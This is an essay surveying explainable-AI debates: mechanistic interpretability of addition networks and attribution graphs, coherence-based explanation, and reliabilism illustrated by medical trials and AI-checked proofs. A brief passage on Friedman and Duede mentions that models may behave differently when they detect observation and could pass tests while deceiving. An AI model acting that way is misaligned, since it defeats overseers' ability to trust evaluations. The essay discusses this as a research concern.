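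Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Its last stage uses ten combinations of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Deleting everything else at that stage halved the network's error, while deleting only those ten made the network do worse than random guessing among the 113 answers. The researchers also found that a simple formula in sines and cosines described 433 of the 512 neurons well. When they replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, the error rose by 3 per cent, from a tiny base, and the network got no more sums wrong than before.

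These experiments could easily have contradicted the account, so it is falsifiable in a way that the story alone would not be. The account isn't quite complete, because scores calculated from the five circles explain 95 per cent of the variation in the network's real scores, and 79 neurons did not fit the formula well. But the network improved when the researchers removed much of what the account left out, so the unexplained part does not seem to be useful.

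Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers detect gradual learning that test results had hidden. Early in training, the network memorised its examples and failed on new sums. Its test error stayed high for thousands more rounds and then fell suddenly, a pattern known as grokking. When Nanda and colleagues measured how much of the network's performance came from the five circles, they found that the method had been forming gradually from roughly round 1,400 to round 9,400, while the error on new sums hardly moved. They still could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

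This success involved a network very different from the ones that worry people. A computer can check all 12,769 sums almost at once, so nobody needs the mechanism to find out whether this network is reliable. Nanda and colleagues also needed a lot of manual work for one simple task, and their result doesn't show whether anyone can do the same for the largest models.

### Two ways to get the same sums right

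In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks can learn to do the same sums by different methods. They trained networks to add modulo 59. One network had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes, and used the method above, which they call the Clock. Another, whose attention they held constant, also got every sum right, but used a method they call the Pizza.

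The Pizza network also puts the numbers on circles. It then takes the point midway between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle, and works out which slice of the circle that point falls in. The two methods score a candidate answer $c$ as follows:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour clock, it is 0.26 for 10 + 5 and 0.97 for 1 + 2. The correct answer to both sums, 3, still gets the top score because the factor shrinks every candidate's score equally. The method fails only for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre of the circle and lies in no slice. Using several circles largely solves this problem, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are not on another. When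 Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three.

A picture of a car with a copyright tag could show that the horse classifier relies on the tag, but no such test can tell these two networks apart. Both get all 3,481 possible sums right, so a complete list of their answers would not show which network used which method. This strongly supports the claim that behaviour may not reveal the mechanism even when every possible input has been tested.

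The claim holds for the answers but not for the scores behind them, which differ. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for 75 per cent. Someone who could see how strongly the network favoured each answer might therefore suspect, without looking inside it, that it used the Pizza method. Williams and colleagues argue more generally that careful study of odd cases and breakdowns can reveal signs of a particular method.

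The result also counts against Kästner and Crook's expectation that insights into one network will often transfer to others, which would make mechanisms easier to find. Among the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, with varying amounts of attention, only about a third arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was lower among deeper networks. If small networks trained on the same addition table can differ this much, a mechanism found in one model is at best a hypothesis about another.

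### The graph behind the Dallas answer

Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen recount an experiment from a set of ten investigations that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. It tested whether Claude Haiku 3.5 gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas or has simply memorised that the two cities go together. Swapping the Texas feature for the California one made the model answer "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link, the swap should not have changed the answer.

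Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to choose which feature to replace. The graph maps which features contributed to which others as the model processed one prompt. It is drawn for a "replacement model" rather than for Claude itself, because each neuron in a language model takes part in a great many features and a map of neurons would be close to unreadable. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build the replacement model by swapping the layers that compute weighted sums for a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable component trained to imitate them. At each layer, the transcoder reads what the original layer would have received. It then predicts the output of that layer and of all the layers after it, as Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes.

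The transcoder imitates the original model imperfectly. For a particular prompt, researchers can add back whatever it missed as a correction, which makes the numbers match the original's but does not explain the missing part. The method also holds the model's attention patterns fixed, according to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, so the graph does not explain why the model attended to particular tokens.

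So the graph directly explains the replacement, and it explains Claude only if the replacement works as Claude does. Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement to a model organism in biology, where researchers study a convenient animal and hope the results carry over. The swap gives some protection against error, because Lindsey and colleagues made it in Claude itself and read Claude's answer. If the graph had been badly wrong, the swap would probably not have had the effect the graph implied. Šekrst and Geld think this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the feature the researchers changed still came from the transcoder. Even so, they treat the Dallas case as the best standard available.

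*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, describes one way the replacement can go wrong. In a toy network whose mechanism the researchers knew, the transcoder matched the outputs but incorrectly represented a chain of several steps as a set of direct links. A common training penalty that keeps the number of active features small encouraged this error. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but two kinds of transcoder sometimes produced sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

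This error would distort an account of a two-step problem like the Dallas question. But in the toy network it hid intermediate steps rather than inventing them, so it casts more doubt on a graph without a middle step than on one that includes Texas. The error also exposes a weakness in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness. Transcoders are trained to match the original model's values at each layer, so an explanation based on one could pass their test of matching activations and still misdescribe how the model computes those values. Elsewhere in their paper, they require the causal structure to match at every stage, and this stronger requirement is preferable.

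The Sacramento result therefore supports only the claim that, on this prompt, Claude's answer depended on an internal state that behaved as a representation of Texas should. The graph may omit things that mattered, and Claude may answer other questions about capitals differently. Several groups have since rebuilt the method for smaller models that anyone can download, so outsiders can at least look for similar steps there.

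### Whether a network has a mechanism at all

In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez thinks that the vocabulary of scientific explanation doesn't fit deep networks. He is answering Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, who argued in 2021 that complexity never makes a thing unexplainable and that standard accounts of scientific explanation apply to deep networks as they would to any natural phenomenon. Páez objects that scientific explanations have to be true, and that nobody can establish that a description of a deep network is true. He says that nobody has direct access to the hidden layers and that many different settings of the weights would do equally well, so nobody can verify which one produced a given output.

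Páez also denies that there is a mechanism to describe. Mechanisms in biology consist of physical parts in particular places that push, bind or carry a charge. The units of a network pass numbers to each other, and Páez regards talk of causes there as an analogy. Real causes do operate in the computer's circuits, but a program may use different circuits each time it runs, and nobody could match the hardware events to the steps of the calculation.

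Páez's argument about access is his weakest. The people who run a model have the weights it actually uses, even though the training data may well not single out those weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can read every number in a network exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, which biologists cannot do. Nanda and colleagues did just this. The objection does apply to a rejected loan applicant, or to anyone who can use a company's model only through a website. They cannot examine the mechanism, although the company could let them.

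Páez's point about physical parts is harder to dismiss. Rabiza replies that neurons are mathematical abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the hardware, but openly assumes this and leaves the argument for another occasion. Woodward's account of explanation supports a better reply. When researchers change the Texas feature and the answer changes as they expected, they show that the answer depends on that feature, and Woodward's account says an explanation needs this kind of dependence. It doesn't matter which transistors held the numbers. Páez says that an account like Woodward's would suit networks more naturally than a mechanical one, so the two sides are closer than his title suggests.

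Páez prefers to speak of understanding rather than explanation, and he thinks people understand a model when they can use what they know about it successfully. He does not require that knowledge to be strictly true, and this is his main disagreement with the mechanists. Suppose someone believes the Clock account of a network that in fact uses the Pizza method. They will predict the answer to every sum correctly. But they would also expect that, if the network had only one circle left, its accuracy would not depend on how far apart the two numbers are, when in fact it falls to zero at certain distances. Someone who only wants sums done could use the false account for years without noticing, but an engineer who wants to shrink or repair the network needs the true one.

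## The case that a coherent account is enough

If someone believes the Clock account of a Pizza network and only wants the network to do sums, that explanation will always be good enough for their purpose. By the standard that Jacovi and colleagues propose, it succeeds until the network does something that contradicts it.

They define an explanation by its effect on the listener. It leaves a person with a mental model, a set of beliefs about how an event came about that shape what the person expects of the AI system. The explanation succeeds if further observations do not contradict this mental model. The same words may therefore succeed with an engineer and fail with a loan applicant who interprets them differently.

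The definition does not include correctness. Jacovi and colleagues think faithfulness is useful, because someone who knows what really produced one output is less likely to be surprised by the next, but they do not require it. They still think that an explanation should not misdescribe what happened, but that listeners may accept one that nobody can verify.

Nobody can watch everything a model will ever do, so the search for contradictions has a budget. When a long enough search finds nothing, Jacovi and colleagues count the explanation as "correct enough", and they leave society or its regulators to decide how long that is. Some simple arithmetic shows what a budget buys. If an account wrongly predicts a share $p$ of a model's outputs, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen tests all agree with it is

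$$(1-p)^n$$

An account that is wrong about one output in a hundred has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 tests and a 5 per cent chance of passing 300. A hundred tests might be enough for a system that suggests films, but hardly for one that advises a parole board. These percentages hold only if the tests are a fair sample of the cases people care about.

When the listener finds a contradiction, they adjust their mental model, perhaps after asking more questions, and test it again. Jacovi and colleagues regard this whole exchange as the explanation and the first answer as only its start, so a contradiction does not mean that the explanation has failed.

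### The car that drove into a wall

Their main example is a self-driving car that crashed. Debris covered the car's camera, so its software mistook a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign, and the car drove at 50. At that speed, a bump in the road that the car could not detect threw it off course. It could no longer steer, and it hit a wall.

Psychologists have found that people understand one another's behaviour through a few kinds of cause, and Jacovi and colleagues sort the causes in the story the same way. The car's *internal representation* is what it took the sign to be and its rule of keeping to the limit. The sign, the camera and the debris are *representation causes* because the listener would expect the car to have read the sign differently if any one of them had been different. The bump is an *external cause*. It did not affect how the car read the sign, but the car would not have crashed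 without it.

A listener grasps each cause by comparing what happened with a contrast case in which that cause is different:

| Case | Limit as the car reads it | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | Crash |
| Clean camera, same bump | 20 km/h | 20 km/h | No crash |
| Dirty camera, no bump | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | No crash |

A contrast case can also be a real event. Someone might say that the car drove down the same road last week with a clean camera, at 20 km/h, and did not crash. With a real event, nobody has to guess what would have happened, although other things, such as the weather, may also have been different.

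A listener who hears only part of an explanation will guess the rest. Someone who learns only that the car registered the limit as 50 may blame an out-of-date map and not think to clean the camera.

Jacovi and colleagues ask readers to suppose that the explanation is true, so the example shows how to build a good explanation, not how a false one could be enough. The explanation would be false if the map really was out of date and the debris made no difference. In that case, an owner who cleaned the camera would see the car do 50 again and would have to give up the debris account. An owner who never drove down that road again would keep the account, and by this standard the explanation would have succeeded.

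### Why not ask for the truth?

Jacovi and colleagues doubt that any explanation of a neural network can be both completely faithful and readable. One reason, according to Sarkar (2022) in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, is that anything short of a full list of weights and activations loses some of what went into a prediction. People can take in only so much, so an explanation of a larger model has to leave out more. Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, similarly says that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. Sarkar, however, thinks that the failure of explanations to keep up with model complexity may matter less than it seems.

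This argument shows that explanations must be incomplete, but not that they must be false. For example, Nanda and colleagues left 79 neurons out of their formula for the addition network, and their experiments still supported the parts they did describe.

People also accept explanations from one another without a guarantee that they are correct. In one of Sarkar's examples, an employee says she was late because her bus was cancelled, and nobody demands a deeper analysis of her motives.

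*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) argues that a short explanation in terms of something like beliefs and desires is often enough to judge whether a machine's decision was justified. Zerilli and his colleagues had recommended this kind of explanation in 2019. Suppose a parole tool linked a prisoner's Hispanic heritage, and a sibling's conviction for union picketing, with high criminality. Knowing this would be enough to challenge the prisoner's score, without any description of the network's layers. Zerilli accepts that the challenge depends on the tool having really used those factors, and he treats successful prediction as the way to check. People do not always check one another's explanations like this, and some of those explanations are made up, so the comparison with people supports only accounts that someone has tested.

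The remaining reason comes from research in cognitive science, which Jacovi and colleagues draw on, that describes explaining as a way of generalising from one event to others. If that is the purpose of explaining, an account that keeps predicting correctly is enough. Zerilli thinks prediction is necessary but not sufficient, because someone could predict everything a system will do by running a copy of it, without learning why it does it. He also accepts that engineers may need a deeper explanation to repair a malfunction.

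### What people can do with a false account

Traditional theories treat an explanation as the correct answer to a question. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018), pragmatic theories treat it as a good answer for a particular audience, so one event can have several explanations.

Páez (2020) thinks purely pragmatic theories of explanation lack objectivity, but in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* he defends understanding that is not strictly true by pointing to the idealised models scientists use, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods". A doctor who uses a neural network will never know it as a computer scientist does, but Páez thinks a simplified substitute, such as a short decision tree, can give the doctor a suitable kind of understanding.

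Páez ties understanding to successful use, so researchers can test for it by asking people to say what would have happened with different inputs, repair the system, or find a way to game it. He cites a 2021 experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues tested whether people could identify the factor that decided a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Rule-based explanations helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice. Explanations that only described what would have changed the advice helped with neither.

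Páez's test closes a gap in Jacovi and colleagues' definition. Read literally, the definition accepts "The model does whatever its training led it to do", because that account leads nobody to expect anything in particular and so will never be contradicted. Jacovi and colleagues plainly don't intend this, since they want people to be able to make predictions, but Páez's test rules the account out directly.

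Sarkar goes further and argues that even a thoroughly wrong account can be useful. For centuries astronomers predicted the movements of the planets very accurately with epicycles, small circles added to orbits around the Earth, although the Earth is not at the centre. Sarkar calls a model "incorrect" when it assumes things that do not exist or denies things that do, which is worse than leaving something out. The epicycle example therefore involves falsehood, unlike the point about compression.

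It also shows where a false account stops being useful. Astronomers could use epicycles to work out where to look for Venus, but Galileo's telescope observations showed that epicycles gave the wrong phases for the planet. Sarkar also limits the argument by pointing out that most technology does mundane work, where mistakes do little harm, and that explanation is key in areas such as medical diagnosis and driverless cars. The argument is therefore weakest in the cases that led people to demand explanations.

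### More than a pleasing story

A story can satisfy a listener without meeting Jacovi and colleagues' standard. They examined four common types of explanation method and found that each left out at least one part of a narrative like the one they gave for the car.

Some methods highlight the words that influenced an output. Suppose a program rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". One reader may think the program responded to a country, and another to a type of food. The two readers would then make different predictions about "Best Indian" and "Best fish", and at least one of them may be wrong.

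Other methods name a concept that the network detected. If the explanation for labelling a cat a carnivore is "whiskers", people will assume that the network responded to the cat's whiskers, when it may have responded to long grass that looks like them. Testing the network on photographs with long grass but no whiskers would expose the error.

Jacovi and colleagues therefore want a complete causal narrative. It should cover what in the input or the training caused the system to represent something, what it represented, how that affected the output, and what would have happened if the cause had been different. They also want listeners to be able to test their own contrast cases on the system. An American credit notice that lists "length of residence" falls well short of this. The European court comes closer by suggesting that a company could say how far different data would have changed the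 result, but the customer still can't test other cases.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, propose similarly varied testing for language models. One of their examples is whether a model believes a statement or merely accepts it, meaning it acts on the statement for present purposes. They argue that current methods of reading a model's activations are too coarse to tell belief from acceptance. A belief should stay the same when only the practical stakes change, but acceptance may not, so they would vary the stakes and observe how the model behaves. They would also vary the prompt, the available tools, the earlier conversation, and the model's training and standing instructions.

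They still think looking inside models is useful, and they note that some models may behave differently when they detect observation. Zerilli had assumed that the systems he discussed were too simple to deceive anyone. If a model can deceive people, it could pass a long series of tests and then behave in ways that contradict the account when nobody is testing it.

### Comparing rival accounts

Jacovi and colleagues' definition judges one account at a time. The philosopher Paul Thagard has a theory for comparing several. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, states it as seven principles, which in plain terms are:

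1. **Symmetry.** If one statement coheres with another, the second coheres equally with the first.
2. **Explanation.** A hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and with any other hypotheses that help to explain it. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker the coherence.
3. **Analogy.** Similar hypotheses that explain similar facts cohere.
4. **Data priority.** Reports of observations have some claim to acceptance on their own.
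5. **Contradiction.** Contradictory statements pull against each other.
6. **Competition.** Hypotheses that explain the same fact are rivals, unless one helps to explain the other or they work together.
7. **Acceptability.** Whether to accept a statement depends on how it coheres with all the others. A hypothesis that explains only a few of many relevant observations loses support.

Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, a listener could defend any account indefinitely by adding an exception for each contradiction. Under Thagard's second principle, each exception counts as another hypothesis and weakens the explanation.

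The sixth principle needs to be applied carefully to neural networks. Thagard allows that one event may have several causes, as when a patient has two diseases. Similarly, the horse classifier relied on the copyright tag for some photographs and on the rider or the hurdles for others. Someone who treated these explanations as rivals would reject one that was partly right.

Thagard's program ECHO turns the principles into a calculation. It gives each statement a number $a$ between −1 (reject) and 1 (accept), starting at 0. Statements that cohere have a positive link $w$ between them, and rivals have a negative one. Each observation also has a positive link to a special unit fixed at 1. At every step, the program adds up the influences on each statement and adjusts its number:

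$$\text{net}_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i$$

$$a_j \leftarrow 0.95\,a_j + \begin{cases}\text{net}_j\,(1-a_j) & \text{if } \text{net}_j > 0\\ \text{net}_j\,(a_j+1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose one person says that a classifier responds only to the shape of a horse, and another says that it responds only to a tag in the photograph. If the only observation is that the classifier labels a tagged photograph of a horse "horse", both accounts explain it, and with Thagard's usual link values of 0.04 and −0.06, both settle at 0.17. If the classifier also labels a car with a pasted tag "horse", only the tag account explains this second observation. The tag account then rises to 0.51 and the shape account falls to −0.17.

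### When two accounts tie

Without the car, the two accounts would have stayed tied. ECHO gives the same number to two accounts that explain the same observations equally simply and have the same links to everything else, because they receive the same input at every step. Jacovi and colleagues' standard can't separate them either. Someone who believed the shape account and someone who believed the tag account would both have a successful explanation, and at least one would be wrong.

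Ties like this also arise in practice. Engineers often replace a slow simulation with a faster model trained to imitate it. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that equally accurate replacements can give conflicting explanations of the same system.

Zerilli describes a more troubling case, in which a tool for predicting reoffending uses criminal history and age, both of which are correlated with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the tool's scores accurately even though the tool does not use race as an input. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it picks up a real correlation. But a prisoner who wanted to contest a score would also need to know whether the tool uses race directly, because showing that it does takes different evidence from showing that its use of arrest records is unfair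 to people of one race.

Defenders of coherence must therefore concede that an explanation can meet their standard and still be wrong about what produced the output. They can reply that this often does no harm, and that when it does, someone should look for a case where the competing accounts predict different outputs. For the horse classifier, pasting a tag onto a picture of a car is enough to create such a case.

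Telling the Clock from the Pizza requires either the scores behind a network's answers or experiments on the network itself, because the answers alone don't distinguish them. Jacovi and colleagues don't make clear whether such experiments count as observing a model's behaviour, though they say that coherence covers more than its final decisions. If the experiments count, coherence will sometimes require the same evidence that Kästner, Crook and other defenders of mechanisms ask for. If they don't, two people could hold contradictory beliefs about how a network adds, test the network on every possible sum, and both have a successful explanation.

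## The case that tested reliability is enough

Someone who has checked every answer the Clock and Pizza networks give can rely on those answers without any belief about how either network works. Reliabilists extend this view to models that nobody can test completely. They hold that believing a model's output is justified if there is good evidence that the model is usually right in similar cases, whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

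### Computational reliabilism

The position comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If today's good cup came from a reliable machine, rather than by luck from a bad one, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good too. The drinker can know this without knowing how the machine heats the water.

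Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. A large simulation has so many steps that no person could check them all, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls essential epistemic opacity. If justified belief required checking every step, nobody could be justified in believing the simulation's results. Durán and Formanek conclude that the justification has to come from outside the calculation, and that a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation.

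Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is verifying that the program solves its equations correctly and validating its results against measurements. The second is agreement between differently built models, and the third is how well the same techniques have worked before. The fourth is expert opinion, which they consider weak evidence by itself.

Their example of agreement between models is a pair of simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and the other simulated whole local populations. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would be infected, because it assumed that people mix evenly. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since both simulations started from identical conditions, and a mistake in those conditions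 would have affected both.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and contrasts it with justification by transparency. On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at it and the person has reason to think the algorithm really worked that way. On Durán's view, a person is justified if the algorithm gives true outputs most of the time and its makers used suitable "reliability indicators" when they designed, coded and maintained it.

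Durán sorts these indicators into three types. Technical performance includes accuracy, error rates and results on unfamiliar kinds of data. Scientific practice concerns how well the algorithm incorporates what experts in its field already know. Social assessment covers the debates, repeated experiments and further tests through which others accept or reject its outputs. Durán thinks none of the three is enough alone, and admits to having no rule for weighing them when they conflict.

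A drug for COVID-19 illustrates the third type. Researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and scientific papers, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment. Other scientists warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be most dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The original team largely accepted the warning, and later laboratory tests supported the drug. Those tests would have been just as informative if a chemist had suggested baricitinib without using the system.

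### The face classifier

Durán's main test case is a network that fails despite an excellent score. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of ranking, which means that it gave the criminal the higher score in about 95 per cent of pairs of one criminal and one non-criminal. Durán treats this, less strictly, as being right about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly shuffled labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

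Durán argues that this network's label does not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's two categories had no connection with research on either. Durán thinks transparency would not help, because knowing which facial measurements produced the label gives no reason to think they indicate criminality.

The conclusion is surely right, but it takes the word "reliable" beyond its ordinary meaning, in which the network was reliable on Wu and Zhang's photographs. Durán calls the network unreliable because it fails the second type of indicator, so a poor fit with established science can outweigh a good measured score. This makes computational reliabilism more demanding than trusting a model because it works. It is also harder to apply, because experts may disagree about how much a poor fit should count against a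 good result.

Durán also dismisses transparency a little too quickly. If the two sets of photographs had come from different sources, the network might have learned to recognise a collar or a background, as the horse classifier learned to recognise a copyright tag. An explanation could expose this. Durán concedes in a footnote that defenders of post hoc explanation might use such explanations to show that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant.

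### Medicine before mechanisms

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that tested reliability is enough in medicine. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the relevant causes almost completely, but doctors mostly can't explain why a treatment works in the same way. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism remains uncertain.

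London adds that people have died from treatments based on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancer and died more often than the control group. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

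These examples are strong evidence against trusting an untested explanation, but weaker evidence against trusting a tested one, such as Nanda and colleagues' account of the addition network, which survived experiments that could have refuted it. The comparison with aspirin is also weak in one respect, because an aspirin tablet contains the same drug in every hospital, while a model's supplier may replace it with a new version, and a different scanner may give it different images. London does ask for repeated audits and for tests on data from varied settings, which aspirin would hardly need.

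Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to the plaques in the scan and mentions her training on thousands of scans and her record of accurate diagnoses. Peters asks what more anyone could want from her. Nobody asks how the neuroradiologist's visual system works. However, only her training and record are evidence of reliability. The plaques are a reason specific to this patient, which a colleague can look at and dispute.

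### The Swedish screening trial

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, provide the kind of evidence that London asks for. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and helped them detect cancers. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the system as version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a commercial product.

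The trial's main measure was interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 women. The ratio of the rates is 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. It was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and it narrowly did so, since the upper limit of 1.18 is just below 1.20. The improvement in detection was statistically significant and held across age groups and breast densities. It also held for invasive cancers, but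 not for those still confined to the tissue where they began. Radiologists also had less reading to do.

None of these numbers depends on knowing how Transpara judges an image. Radiologists stayed involved throughout, so the numbers are not evidence that the software could work alone. But their involvement helps answer a criticism of London by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022). In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, they argue that patients may sometimes do better with a less accurate model that doctors understand, because a prediction helps only if doctors interpret it well and patients accept it. The Swedish researchers measured what happened after radiologists had used the system's advice, well or badly, which they could not have done by testing the software only on stored images.

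### Results that anyone can check

A mathematical result doesn't need even this kind of evidence, because someone can check the result itself. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to refute the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that if a certain determinant, calculated from the derivatives of a system of polynomials, is a nonzero constant, then other polynomials can recover the system's inputs from its outputs.

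Refuting it takes only one system that has such a determinant but gives the same output for two different inputs. The counterexample was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. A student with algebra software could check something that short in minutes, after which it doesn't matter how often Fable 5 is wrong about mathematics.

Most proofs are far too long for people to check line by line, so mathematicians increasingly write them in a formal language that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a new theorem from August. A staff member had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, which says that all the zeros of a particular function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Claude failed,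 but it proved that the fraction of zeros on the line is at least a certain value, higher than mathematicians had previously established.

Anthropic published several documents about the theorem, including Claude's paper, a formalised proof, Claude's explanation of how it arrived at the result, and detailed transcripts of its work. A reader who doubts the theorem needs only the formal proof and a check that its final line states the theorem. Claude's explanation of the discovery could be wrong in every detail and the theorem would still be true. The transcripts are evidence about the search. Claude was sceptical of its own finding at first and needed some encouragement, but that doesn't affect where the zeros lie. The proof also doesn't depend on knowing which parts of the network produced the key idea, and none of the documents identifies them.

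Knowing that a theorem is true is also different from understanding why. The same month, Anthropic had Claude formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995 in 129 pages that took months to verify. Claude worked for 11 days, largely by itself, and produced a proof 13 million lines long. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof uses only the three standard axioms of Lean, a widely used proof checker, and leaves no step unproved. A mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

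A proof checker must be reliable too. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits showed, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, that a bug in Lean let it accept a very short, bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. It gives no reason to doubt Fermat's Last Theorem, and other proofs can be rechecked on the corrected version. But the bug illustrates a problem that Durán and Formanek acknowledge. They require every source of reliability to be reliable too, and they admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

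For proofs, the chain of checks soon reaches software that people wrote and can read. Trail of Bits could find a specific fault in Lean, and Lean's developers could repair it, because they understood how Lean works. Trust in a machine-checked proof therefore depends partly on people understanding the checker's mechanism, rather than the model's.

### The people behind an average

Few of the decisions that worry people can be checked this way. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid, so it can't tell from its own records how often its refusals were mistaken. It has to estimate this from the customers it accepted, who may differ from those it refused.

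An average can also hide a group for whom a model works badly. Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 98 per cent of the patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, and for 68 per cent of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.68 = 0.95$$

A patient from the smaller group who hears "95 per cent" has been badly misinformed. Reliabilists can reply that this calls for better testing, with separate results for each group, and the Swedish trial did report results by age and breast density. But every patient belongs to many groups at once, and narrower groups contain fewer people to test. Researchers also have to suspect that a group matters before they can report results for it.

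A system tested under some conditions may also be used under others. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States, although Durán notes that journalists found many of the claims about it exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. This suggests that the American record did not carry over, though it doesn't prove that Watson's recommendations were wrong. Durán responds that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and that developers should test it on data unlike the data they trained it on. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity a problem in medicine partly because it can undermine efforts to ensure that a model will work elsewhere.

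A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia is a harder case. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that it was more accurate than the alternatives, but that it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. It did so because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Caruana's team chose less accurate models that they could read and correct. London objects that the network's prediction was true of patients who receive standard care. The mistake would be to use it for a different purpose, such as deciding who can safely go home, without testing it for that purpose.

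London is right about the prediction, but the hospital's records could not have revealed the danger. Nearly every asthma patient in them had received the extra care, so the network would have passed any test on those records. It would have become inaccurate only once a hospital acted on its scores and sent asthma patients home. A randomised trial would probably have exposed the problem, but by harming some of the participants. It would have been safer to check first how the network treated asthma by changing only that entry in a patient's record, as a lender could change one entry in a loan application.

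### The person who was misjudged

In the Swedish trial, screening with AI still missed about one cancer in five. A woman whose cancer it missed may want to know why, and she can't learn that from the sensitivity figure. A reliabilist could reply that screening by two radiologists without AI missed more than a quarter, and that a radiologist who overlooks a tumour can't always say why either.

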